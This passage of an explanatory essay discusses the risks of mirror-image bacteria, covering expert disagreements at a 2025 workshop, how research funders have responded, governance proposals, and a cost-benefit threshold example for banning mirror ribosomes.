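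This is a better argument than a list of resemblances, because it identifies the mechanisms that would fail. Mirror molecules also provide some direct evidence. They are stable and provoke little immune response, which is partly why they interest drug developers. But a living bacterium is much more complicated than a drug, and the immune system has more than one way to detect it.

At a workshop in Washington in September 2025, experts disagreed about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records that the microbiologist Karl Thompson thought significant evidence for judging the threat was missing. Nicholas Adams and Lynn Rothschild pointed out that what we know about survival comes from organisms that survived, while the fossil record is full of others that did not. A mirror bacterium might die out too. Participants also disagreed about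 how the immune system would respond, and Romy Chakraborty thought it was too early to choose ways to reduce the risk.

Andrew Ellington suggested that research stop at the mirror ribosome, the machine that would make mirror proteins, because it might lead to a system that copies itself. Joel Schneider replied that significant technical hurdles may still separate a mirror ribosome from a living cell. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists treat mirror ribosomes as a red line.

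The warning has already affected research funding. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life. The main British funding body has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The United Nations' scientific advisers want policy in place well before mirror life becomes feasible, but they consider the risks of mirror molecules low (UNU).

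Other groups have preferred to develop rules alongside the science. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes a meeting where more than 125 people took this approach instead of debating whether the work should ever happen. Cara's *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (June 2026) reported that some scientists were still pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions.

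Restraint is probably much easier to arrange for mirror bacteria than it was for fission. BBC Science Focus reports that no group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism, though governments funded such projects as recently as 2019. It also reports that experts think creating one would take another 10 to 30 years. Nobody has an obvious military or commercial reason to hurry, and a ban on mirror bacteria would still allow most work on mirror drugs.

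Under the planning rule, a more costly measure needs a higher probability of harm to justify it. Suppose a mirror epidemic would cost $10 trillion and an agreement not to create mirror organisms would avert half of that. If the agreement cost $1 billion in lost research, it would be justified if the probability of an epidemic exceeded 0.02%. If a broader ban also stopped useful work on mirror molecules and cost $50 billion, the threshold would be 1%. People who agree about the danger could therefore disagree about whether to ban mirror ribosomes.

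Building a mirror bacterium to find out whether it is dangerous would create the risk the warning describes. A safer first step, which Schneider and the immunologist Purvesh Khatri raised at the workshop, is to test agreed mirror components in animals or in small laboratory-grown tissues. The case for a broad ban would be weaker if immune systems detected the components easily, and stronger if they did not.
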